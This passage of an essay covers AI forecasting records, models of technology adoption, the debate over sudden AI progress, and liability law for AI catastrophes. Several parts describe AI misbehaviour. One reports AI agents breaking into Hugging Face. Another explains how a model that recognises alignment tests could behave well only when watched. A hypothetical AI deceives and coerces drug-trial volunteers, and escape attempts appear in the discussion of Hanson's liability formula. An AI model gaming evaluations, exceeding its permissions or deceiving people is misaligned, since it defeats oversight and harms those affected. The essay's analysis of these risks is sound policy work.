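Hanson's forecast was one man's opinion, given in an interview. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, collected many more forecasts in a form it could score. From June to October, 169 people took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events a few months or years ahead. They answered 172 questions and earned rewards for accuracy and for persuading one another.

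By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the Institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the 38 questions concerned AI's performance on mathematics problems (MATH), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), questions about long passages of text (QuALITY) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

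| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the group with the better general record underestimated it more. But both were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the specialists' was 0.60 million. The actual amount was about 0.01 million. Experts apparently don't consistently overestimate or underestimate new technology.

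Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but their individual forecasts were less accurate than assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal. The median was probably a little better than assuming no change, but no better than extending the trend.

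Participants in the tournament also estimated the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among specialists, and months of debate barely moved either group. The Forecasting Research Institute hoped that short-term accuracy would show whom to believe, but it found almost no relationship between how well people had done on the 38 questions and how worried they were about the next century. How well someone predicted AI's mathematical ability doesn't determine whether they are right about extinction. More questions will come due in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and specialists 9 percent.

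Later forecasts still underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025 Todd joined another of the Institute's panels and predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Although he was more optimistic than most of the panel, AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by the following September. Todd thinks he went wrong partly by assuming a pace midway between the fast trend since 2024 and the slower one before it. Company leaders' forecasts were more accurate. He found that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually happened in six to eighteen.

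### Two stories about the future

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, instead wrote a year-by-year story of the near future, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). He wrote it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. A detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, but it makes specific claims that other people can check.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) scored Kokotajlo's 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. By the evaluator's yearly counts, 19 were right, 9 were partly right or ambiguous, and 7 were wrong. Five of the seven wrong predictions were for 2024, the most distant year. The evaluator considered the overall pace about right and admitted that the scoring was subjective. Clara Collier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for the magazine *Asterisk*, was more impressed and called the predictions "frighteningly accurate" in *Before he wrote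 AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026).

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also lists several of his mistakes. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. AI mastered the board game Diplomacy about three years sooner than he expected. He also predicted a surge of AI-written propaganda, which had not appeared by April 2025. He was more accurate about AI's ability to write propaganda than about the harm it would cause.

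People remember this forecast because it did well, and they have forgotten many others from 2021. Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a fairer test because it was famous before anyone knew how it would turn out. In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. Kokotajlo and his four co-authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

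AI Futures Project has graded its predictions several times. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress at about 65 percent of the predicted speed on quantitative measures. For example, the forecasters had expected AI to fix 85 percent of the software problems in a standard test by mid-2025, but the best system fixed 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly ahead of the forecast. The forecasters had also expected no more public incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, and they conceded that a chatbot's "MechaHitler" episode might count against that prediction.

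Outsiders reached broadly similar conclusions. In April, the *AI 2027 Tracker* rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track and 4 as behind, with the rest unclear or too early to judge. Its author thought the risks were arriving before the abilities that were supposed to cause them. The forecasters at FutureSearch, who had expected slower progress and found the scenario far-fetched, wrote a year later that many of its details looked "scarily close".

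By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised the estimated speed to between 70 and 90 percent of the scenario's. The latest check, from 10 November, used figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

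This result surprised them as well. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied a less than 4 percent chance of so large an acceleration. METR's estimate is also rough, since METR would not have been surprised if the true speed were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one.

Their forecast dates have changed a lot. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers was late 2029. In April it was mid-2028, and in August it was November 2027. Also in August, Lifland gave such AI a one-in-ten chance of arriving by June 2027 and the same chance of arriving after October 2070. They study the question full time, share a model and look at the same evidence.

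### Which mistakes favour waiting

Sceptics of planning can fairly say that a predicted date that moves by two years in eight months is a poor basis for a law. They may also suspect that officials would use bad forecasts because they have nothing better. Gardner and Tetlock report that when the economist Kenneth Arrow, then a young army statistician, found that month-long weather forecasts were worthless, his superiors replied that the general knew this but "needs them for planning purposes".

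Planners answer that forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress, which made waiting look safe. Someone who believed Hanson in 2019 had good reason to save the money for later. In the invented example of the foundation with $1 million, a person who expects twenty years but has three may wait when they should be spending. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level in mathematics by 2025, and a government that treated this as zero would have had no plan for it.

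The planners have the stronger argument about AI. If a date is uncertain, it could be early as well as late, and people who would need years to respond have to take the early dates seriously. But it doesn't follow that forecasters will keep predicting dates that are too late. Those who have just moved their estimates earlier could now be predicting AI too soon, as forecasters did with nuclear power. The argument also doesn't carry over to assemblers, which Joy expected too soon.

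There is also more agreement about the near future than the dispute over dates suggests. Extending the current trend has worked fairly well for a year or two at a time, both in the tournament and in AI, although forecasters still have to choose the right trend. That is long enough to set the triggers in an if-then commitment but too short for most treaties.

People check forecasts of what would help least often. In 2011 Gardner and Tetlock asked readers to imagine a system in which both sides of a policy debate would say beforehand what results they expected and what would prove them wrong. They used earthquakes as an example of something people can prepare for well without knowing when it will happen. An earthquake in Christchurch killed 181 people in 2011, while a somewhat larger one in Haiti the year before had killed hundreds of thousands, and they attributed the difference to New Zealand's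 stronger buildings. But engineers had learned how to strengthen buildings from many earlier earthquakes. They also had a rough idea of how likely another one was, which was needed to judge how much strengthening was worth paying for.

AI planners have much less evidence to work with. Lifland and colleagues conclude from their new dates that companies should urgently pause or slow down, and that an international agreement should follow. The dates make it more urgent to decide, but whether a pause would reduce the danger depends on other things, such as whether China would join it and whether researchers would use the extra time well. Nobody has a scored record of predicting those.

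## Whether early failures leave time to learn

If nobody can reliably predict which measures will help, people will have to learn partly from failures. Bostrom objected that people can't learn from a failure that no one survives. Advocates of feedback reply that most failures are far less severe. A simple calculation shows how much depends on the proportion of failures that people survive.

Let *f* be the share of a technology's serious failures that are unrecoverable, and *k* the number of failures people must go through before they learn a fix. If each failure is independent of the others, then

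chance of surviving the lesson = (1 − *f*)^*k*

Suppose society must go through ten failures to learn how to manage a technology safely. If each failure has a 2 percent chance of being unrecoverable, society has about an 82 percent chance of surviving all ten, but at 20 percent that falls to about 11 percent. Society's chance of surviving long enough to learn can therefore differ greatly even when its courts, regulators and engineers learn equally quickly.

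| Share of failures that are unrecoverable | Ten failures to learn | Five failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 10% | 35% | 59% | 90% |
| 20% | 11% | 33% | 80% |

Planning can help by lowering either number. Containment, backup systems and a slow release lower *f* because they reduce the damage a failure does. Incident reports lower *k* because they let every company learn from one company's accident. Research that helps investigators know what to look for also lowers *k*. Starting from the bottom left of the table, halving *f* helps about as much as halving *k*. Even in the top left, the chance of ruin is 18 percent, which few people would knowingly accept in order to learn.

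Nobody knows either number for AI or assemblers. Experience is a poor guide to *f* because anyone alive to check the record will find no unrecoverable failures in it, whatever the true share is.

Failures are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose experts think *f* is equally likely to be 2 percent or 38 percent. The average is 20 percent, but the chance of surviving ten failures is about 41 percent, because in the safer case society would probably survive them all. Weak systems usually come before powerful ones, so early failures may be the safest to learn from. If *f* were 2 percent for the first failure and rose by two points each time, society would have a 73 percent chance of surviving the first five but only a 31 percent chance of surviving all ten. That is a reason to study even small accidents closely.

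People learn most from small accidents when large ones would have the same cause. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that minor and existential AI disasters would both come from misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. If so, correcting the misalignment behind minor failures might prevent the worst one. But a company under pressure may stop only the visible failures, and it would then release a more powerful system with the same flaw.

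### How fast to adopt a technology that might be harmful

Two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have studied a gentler version of the problem, in which society always survives. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how quickly an economy should take up a technology that might turn out to be harmful. They assume the following:

- Every industry starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster.
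- The new technology may or may not have a disaster in store. If it does, the disaster comes at a random date.
- The more capable the technology is by then, the more damage it does.
- After the disaster, some industries can go back to the old technology and others are stuck. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots even after finding that pupils learn less with them.
- Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming.

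An industry should then switch once

extra output this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × value of the resulting losses

When some industries would be unable to switch back from a new technology, it is worth waiting for years without a failure to accumulate before adopting it. If every industry could always switch back, there would be no reason to wait, and each should adopt the technology as soon as it was better than the old one.

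In an example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, after 20 years on average. Half the industries using the technology would be unable to stop, and would suffer yearly damage of one to five times what they produce. Twenty years without a disaster would lower the chance that one is still to come from 20 percent to about 8 percent. If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, then by their formula about 3 percent of industries would use it after 20 years, half after 35, and all soon after 40.

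If the technology improves 1.8 percentage points faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years. The paper's most surprising result is that a better technology can warrant slower adoption. A faster-improving technology would do more damage if it went wrong. Its benefits also lie further in the future, so a few years' delay would sacrifice relatively little.

Without regulation, companies would adopt a transformative technology too soon, because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government could improve the outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk looked low enough.

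The disaster in their example is severe, but on average half the affected industries escape it and the economy carries on. They assume that each industry's chance of escape is independent, so the whole economy is never trapped at once and *f* in the earlier arithmetic is zero. The example gives planners a case for going slowly that does not depend on extinction. It supports detailed plans less strongly, since the government in it mostly waits and watches.

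### What people learn by waiting

The result depends on people learning simply as time passes. Acemoglu and Lensman assume, for simplicity, that evidence of a disaster arrives at the same rate regardless of how many industries use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans instead assumes that harm shows up only when the technology is used, and that wider use makes people more likely to notice it.

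Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 a year but has a 30 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 a year. Using it for one year would lose 0.2 on average (1 − 0.3 × 4), so a cautious government would refuse. But suppose a year of full use would reveal whether the technology was harmful, while waiting would reveal nothing. People would stop using it if it was harmful, and otherwise society would gain 1 the following year. If the government values next year's gains at 90 percent of this year's, the second year adds 0.63 on average (0.9 × 0.7). This exceeds the 0.2 lost in the first year, so the trial is worthwhile.

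This works because people can stop using the technology. When they can't, Gans finds that caution is justified again, and the best policy may be to limit use of the technology or not use it at all. Merck could withdraw Vioxx, for example, but people would not be able to stop a self-copying machine once it was loose.

The two papers disagree less about caution than about how people discover dangers. A delay gives researchers time to find dangers that show up in the laboratory, but if a danger shows up only in real use, a delay merely postpones its discovery along with the technology's benefits. AI probably poses both kinds of danger, because researchers can test for some dangerous abilities but can't reproduce everything that millions of users will try.

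### Putting a figure on the damage

Both calculations also need an estimate of how bad the disaster would be. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) asked how anyone would make that estimate before a disaster happened. Doctors worried about a new drug know what liver damage looks like and what it costs to treat, so they only have to find out how often the drug causes it. Nobody has a list of possible AI disasters and how much harm each would do. Analysts also tend to assume that the worst possible disaster would resemble the worst one so far.

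The objection is serious because the estimate can reverse the advice. Acemoglu and Lensman's surprising result, that a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly, holds only where the yearly damage would exceed the yearly benefit. Where the damage would be smaller, a faster-improving technology should be adopted faster, though still gradually. A government that could not tell which was true of an industry would not know whether rapid progress was a reason to speed up adoption or slow it down.

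They accept that regulators need some knowledge of the likely damage, and think it reasonable to assume that regulators have it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, already sorts uses of AI by how risky they seem. They also note that when the damage is uncertain, any chance of a very large loss justifies a longer delay. This is useful to a government that wants to be careful, but it doesn't help a government decide how careful to be.

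Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group of people write detailed stories of possible disasters and that insurance underwriters separately estimate their likelihood and cost. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind blowing from the southwest. Such an exercise can correct both complacency and panic because it turns a vague fear into a sequence of events that people can question. But the insurers knew which buildings stood downwind, while an underwriter pricing an AI catastrophe would have much less to go on and could produce a precise figure that was wrong by a factor of a hundred.

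### Hanson and Yudkowsky on lumpiness

The number of failures people get to study also depends on how a technology advances. If AI improves in many small steps, the first failures will be minor ones in weak systems. After one large jump, the first serious failure might come from a system that nobody can stop.

Hanson has argued about this with Yudkowsky for well over a decade. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he describes Yudkowsky's scenario, nicknamed "foom", in which one team finds a few key insights that lead to a sudden jump to overwhelming power. Hanson thought such a jump possible but unlikely. He replies that breakthroughs look large only within a narrow field. They average out to fairly smooth progress across an area as broad as energy or transport, and "mental tasks" is an even broader category.

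He used a simple calculation to show why the answer matters for planning. If human-level AI is two centuries away on average and will arrive all at once, at a random moment, it has a 1-in-200 chance of arriving next year. He told AI Impacts that this chance was high enough to do something about. If human-level AI instead needs thousands of small advances, it might come 10 percent sooner or later than expected, but almost certainly not next year.

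This dispute rests on a disagreement about what intelligence is. Hanson thinks it is a large collection of tools, most of them useful for only a few things, so no single discovery could improve them all. People who expect a jump tend to think intelligence has a simple core that researchers have not yet found.

Part of Hanson's evidence is the human brain, which, as he reads the research, has much the same structure as a chimpanzee's, with modest improvements that let people copy one another well enough to accumulate culture. That counts against a single brilliant redesign as the source of human abilities. But it gives little comfort about the consequences, because small steps in ability can still produce a large jump in power. These improvements took one species past a threshold, and the others never had a chance to respond.

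### The gap between rivals

One way to test the dispute is to measure how big a lead the top AI developer has, since in Yudkowsky's scenario one team gets far ahead of everyone else. A useful comparison is between the best open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, and the closed models that companies keep on their own computers.

Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best open models had lagged behind the best closed ones by an average of four months on its own index of abilities, a difference similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that on another index the gap has narrowed from almost ten months in late 2024 to about two to three and a half months.

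These figures favour Hanson, with some caveats. Developers may tune their models to well-known tests, which could make the lag look shorter. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions were public but eight to ten on private ones. The comparisons also leave out the leading companies' unreleased models. A lead of a few months also matters more when progress is faster.

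A narrow gap preserves the competition that Hanson relies on to keep any one system in check. But if a company discovers a dangerous ability in its newest model, people may be able to download a similar model a few months later. Taking Vioxx off the market took far longer, even though only one company had to act.

### A sudden acceleration

Evidence from inside OpenAI points the other way. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, contains a record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly an AI model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, compared 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code. Loss on a logarithmic scale had fallen by about 0.022 a year since 2022, but from February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly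 seven times as fast.

Hanson's picture of smooth progress did not prepare anyone for a change of that size. The change might still have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger models, and that its president had described the model released around March as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, many small steps reached the public at once. People outside the company are the ones who have to respond, and they would still have experienced these steps as a jump.

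Loss is also an incomplete measure of what AI can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 149 for its o3, though the two models had roughly the same loss. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan 2026), also points out that loss does not account for this stage.

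The opposite mismatch occurred in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but two broad measures of capability did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that AI models differ in how well they use a longer answer. A regulator watching only loss would have missed the leap to o3, and might have warned in 2026 of a leap that the other measures did not show.

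METR's separate estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed also raises the possibility of AI improving in small steps that come faster and faster. Each generation would help to build the next. This would not require any single insight, but people could run out of time to respond just as they would after a jump. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a simple extrapolation of this process, which leads to superintelligence within a year.

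Davidson (2026) is more cautious in *Updates from METR report*. He now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he did before, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow what follows. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist doubts that the process has begun. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason, and then stayed steady. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, but Anthropic may just have benefited later from the same technique.

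The two kinds of evidence are more compatible than they seem. Rivals are close together, so there is little evidence so far that one team will suddenly pull far ahead. But the whole group can speed up at once, and competitors a few months apart can all reach a dangerous ability in the same year. Hanson may therefore be right that progress rarely comes in large lumps, and the time to learn from early failures could still shrink.

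### Failures that nobody sees

People can learn from a survivable failure only if they notice it. Some failures are obvious, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. For subtler dangers, developers rely on tests meant to bring out bad behaviour where it can do no harm. These tests are the closest equivalent in AI to Drexler's sealed laboratory.

The method works less well if the system recognises that it is being tested. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study of 19 alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as intended, and 36 tests of ability. Recent AI models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like bait.

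An AI model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently because of it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new model would do something dangerous in real use, and that a test would expose nine out of ten such models if they behaved naturally. A pass would lower the chance of danger to about 1 percent. In the worst case, a dangerous model would behave well whenever it suspected a test. If it suspected one 95 percent of the time, a pass would lower the chance only from 10 percent to 9.6 percent.

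Repeating the test would help, because a dangerous model that gave itself away in 4.5 percent of tests would have about a 90 percent chance of doing so at least once in fifty. But this assumes that its suspicion of being tested varies at random from one test to the next. If it stops suspecting a test only in dull situations where it has nothing to gain, fifty tests may reveal little more than one test would.

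If an AI model misbehaves even when it suspects it is being tested, the failure still reveals a problem. But a pass becomes poor evidence that the model is safe, and companies rely on passes when they decide whether to release it. Researchers can build more realistic tests or observe models in ordinary use. Gans's argument for learning through adoption applies to the second option, but he found that argument strongest where people could undo what they had adopted.

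### Warnings that people cannot afford to heed

Tan argues that AI developers would keep racing even after a warning shot that everyone understood. Suppose two rivals are each convinced that the other will release a very powerful AI whatever happens, with a 30 percent chance that it ruins them both. A developer that goes first has a 70 percent chance of winning everything. One that waits faces the same 30 percent chance of ruin and otherwise loses. Because the risk of ruin is the same either way, making the ruin worse does not change the choice. A disaster that only showed how bad things could get would therefore not slow either developer down.

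The argument is valid, but it makes two strong assumptions, that waiting does nothing to reduce the danger and that the loser gets almost nothing. If a warning shot revealed a flaw that a month's work could fix, waiting would lower the risk and the terms would no longer cancel. The narrow gaps between today's developers also suggest that coming second can still be worth a good deal, unless the first to reach some threshold gains a permanent lead.

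Tan also cites a more hopeful 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. It shows that two rivals can both hold back, with neither having a reason to start racing, if they fear a misaligned AI more than they value going first. The rivals in this model decide before a race begins, whereas those in Tan's are already racing. A warning would therefore help most if it came early, while both sides could still choose restraint. For a race already under way, Tan would change the incentives by making the winner share the prize and making developers pay for the harm they cause.

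## Whether liability and insurance can deter a catastrophe

Hanson also relies on making companies pay for harm to protect bystanders. A company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it, so liability can make people safer without any lawsuit, even though a court can't act until somebody gets hurt. With a catastrophe, that reason may be missing because the company couldn't pay or nobody would be left to sue it.

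### How liability works before an accident

Suppose a chemical company stores a liquid that would do $10 million of damage if it leaked. The company can do nothing, fit a better valve, or fit the valve and build a wall around the tank.

| Precaution | Cost | Chance of a leak | Expected damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $1 million | $1 million |
| Valve | $200,000 | 4% | $400,000 | $600,000 |
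| Valve and wall | $500,000 | 2% | $200,000 | $700,000 |

If the company must pay for the damage from any leak, it will fit the valve, because that costs it least overall. No official has to work out which precaution is worthwhile. The valve is also the best choice for society, since the wall would cost $300,000 and prevent only $200,000 of expected damage.

The economist Steven Shavell has studied this kind of reasoning for decades. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, puts it in general terms. If a company spends *x* on precautions, leaving a probability *p*(*x*) of harm *h*, then society wants the lowest possible value of

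*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

A company that pays for all the harm it causes wants the same thing.

The example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays however careful it was. American courts more often apply a negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it took less care than the court expected. If the court expected a valve, the company would fit one and owe nothing. It could then ignore the remaining $400,000 of expected damage, and might store more of the liquid than it should.

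Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at Touro University, thinks negligence liability is a poor way to control AI for a similar reason. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, he pointed out that a court asks whether a driver who hit a pedestrian was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. A court probably wouldn't ask whether a company should have built an AI system at all. Victims would also have to name a precaution the company should have taken, which is hard when nobody knows how to make the system safe.

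Strict liability avoids both problems, and American courts already apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite. Weil wants them to treat the training and release of some AI systems the same way. He thinks existing law allows this, but doesn't expect judges to do it until somebody persuades them that AI is unusually dangerous.

### Liability compared with safety rules

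Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), which a law journal published in 1984. He identified four things that determine which works better:

- whether companies or the government know more about the risk
- whether a company could pay for all the harm it might do
- whether it might escape a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to run

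Companies usually know their own products best, which is an argument for relying on liability. A maker of carbon nanotubes knows how its workers handle them, but it may not know what nanotubes do to lungs over thirty years, and it has little reason to find out if the answer would help people sue. In 2008, researchers in Edinburgh reported that long nanotubes injected into mice caused inflammation much like that from asbestos. A rule that requires testing can produce knowledge that neither the company nor the government had.

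AI developers have an even greater advantage over officials. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argued against lawyers who would use liability mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil told the podcast AXRP that a regulator must know how large a danger is and what to do about it, whereas liability leaves the company to work out what to do. This is a good argument where companies know which measures work, or could find out. Where they can't, liability may still lead them to delay a release.

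A more serious problem is that a company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Asbestos claims drove the manufacturer Johns-Manville into bankruptcy in 1982, and many other companies after it. A leading AI developer could pay for a fatal crash or a leak of customers' data, but not for a pandemic that its model had helped somebody to start.

Nanomaterial makers might also escape lawsuits. If nanotubes caused a disease that took decades to develop, patients might not know whose product had made them ill, and the manufacturer might no longer exist. AI harms may be easier to trace, because a particular system injures particular people. But one company might train a model, a second adapt it and a third sell it. Weil said that most American states let a victim collect the full amount from any one responsible company, which can then recover a share from the others. This rule would be little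 help if a criminal had anonymously downloaded a free model and used it to cause the harm.

Lawsuits are expensive, too. Shavell reports estimates that for every dollar a victim receives, the parties and courts spend at least another dollar. But they spend it only after harm has occurred, while inspectors have to examine safe products as well. This favours liability for nanomaterials, because many companies use them. AI has only a handful of leading developers, so the government could supervise all of them fairly cheaply.

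Shavell concluded that liability suited most ordinary accidents, but that serious hazards to health or the environment also needed direct rules. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that using both is generally best, because regulators know too little to set ideal rules, and liability alone gives companies that might escape a lawsuit or go bankrupt too little reason to be careful.

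Lawmakers who use both regulation and liability must decide whether a company that obeys the rules should still be liable. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that it sometimes should not, because fear of lawsuits can make companies abandon inventions that would benefit society more than their makers. Weil wants any new AI law to state that it doesn't replace liability. His position seems better suited to advanced AI at present, because developers would have little reason to look for measures that regulators hadn't thought of if meeting an official standard protected them from lawsuits.

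### When the company can't pay

If the chemical company had only $2 million, it would leave the valve out, even though society would still be better off with it. The company could lose no more than $2 million in a leak, so doing nothing would cost it $200,000 on average (10 percent of $2 million). Fitting the valve would cost it about $280,000, including the average loss from the remaining 4 percent chance of a leak. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

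A very large company can also cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose an AI developer worth $500 billion is about to release a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 billion. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is at most $5 billion (1 percent of $500 billion), and its legal incentive to be careful is at most a twentieth of what it should be.

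Now suppose that another $20 billion of testing would halve the risk. The testing would prevent $50 billion of expected harm but save the company only $2.5 billion, so the company would skip it. Its calculation would be the same if the possible harm were $100 trillion. As Weil explained in Noema, a company that is already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care how much worse the damage might be.

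Weil accepts that a company's owners and staff would also suffer in a catastrophe, but thinks their share of the total loss would be far too small to guide them properly. He imagines a company with an even chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. American regulators value preventing a death at roughly $10 million. At that value, eight billion deaths would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of them would be an expected loss of $80 billion. The company's expected gain is $50 billion, so the gamble could make sense for its shareholders while being bad for everyone else.

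In principle, a government could avoid the problem by taxing a model's expected harm before its release. The developer worth $500 billion could afford a tax of $100 billion, even though it could never pay $10 trillion after a catastrophe. But someone would first have to know that the risk was 1 percent. Weil, who used to campaign for carbon taxes, pointed out that every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, while two AI models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A tax based on size would therefore charge a careful developer as much as a careless one for a model of the same size.

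### Damages for near misses

Courts can already raise damages to account for harm that would otherwise go unpaid. If polluters are caught only half the time, Shavell notes, doubling the damages makes them pay, on average, for all the harm they cause. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil applies this idea to disasters for which no company could pay. He would have courts add punitive damages, a sum beyond the victims' losses, when an AI system causes limited harm that could easily have been far worse.

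Weil's example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and a few hundred become ill. The system would plainly hurt people to reach its goal, and its developer probably couldn't have been sure that its failure would be so limited. The Hugging Face break-in, which has already led to a lawsuit, might raise similar questions.

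In the earlier example, the developer's expected liability was $95 billion too low. Suppose its model also has a 20 percent chance of causing a near miss. To close the gap, a court would have to award damages of $475 billion for each near miss ($95 billion divided by 0.2), which the company could just about pay. If the chance of a near miss were only 5 percent, the award would have to be $1.9 trillion, which is more than the company is worth.

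| Chance of a near miss | Damages needed each time | Most the company would expect to pay, as a share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $190 billion | 100% |
| 20% | $475 billion | 100% |
| 5% | $1.9 trillion | 30% |
| 1% | $9.5 trillion | 10% |

In this example, the scheme works fully only if a near miss is at least 19 times as likely as the catastrophe. It still helps if a near miss is less likely than that. Even with a 5 percent chance of a near miss, the company would expect to pay six times as much as it would under ordinary liability.

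Weil emphasised that this can work without a near miss, as long as a developer believes that one is likely and that the developer would have to pay for it. He conceded, however, that a developer might fix only the milder failures, and that some dangers may produce no near misses, so society would need other policies for those.

Tan similarly argues that a developer can't tell beforehand whether an unsafe system would cause a small disaster or a fatal one, so the prospect of paying for a small one discourages it from risking either. But in Tan's model of two rivals, liability removes the incentive to race recklessly only when it equals the full loss to both of them. No real company could pay that after a global disaster, so Tan's deterrent, like Weil's, depends on a good chance that a failure would be survivable and that the company could pay the damages.

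Juries would also have to estimate the danger. With the chance of a near miss held at 20 percent, lowering the estimated chance of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would cut the award from $475 billion to $47.5 billion, and experts' estimates for AI differ by much more than a factor of ten. Weil thinks errors matter little if juries are right on average, since a developer responds to what it expects to pay. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post that sets out the calculation, he asks researchers to help with the estimates. They might be able to test a failed system to see how much worse it could have behaved. But nobody has observed enough catastrophes to know whether juries would overestimate or underestimate the danger on average.

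American law is a further obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, but Weil's scheme would apply even to a developer that had been reasonably careful. The Constitution also limits the size of awards, and in 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of more than nine times the victims' losses would seldom be acceptable. If the patients in the drug trial lost $100 million between them, an award of $475 billion would be 4,750 times that. Weil doesn't expect judges to drop the recklessness requirement themselves, but he thinks state legislatures could, and that a clear statute might satisfy the Supreme Court.

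### Hanson's formula

Hanson had already proposed something similar for the "foom" scenario, which he considers unlikely. He wanted a policy that would help a good deal if the danger was real and have few drawbacks if it wasn't. In *Foom Liability*, he combined strict liability, compulsory insurance and extra damages for incidents that resemble the start of a takeover. He reasoned that for any sudden escape by an AI there should be many more failed attempts, so developers who worked to avoid failed attempts would also make a successful escape less likely.

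His formula for the damages is

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

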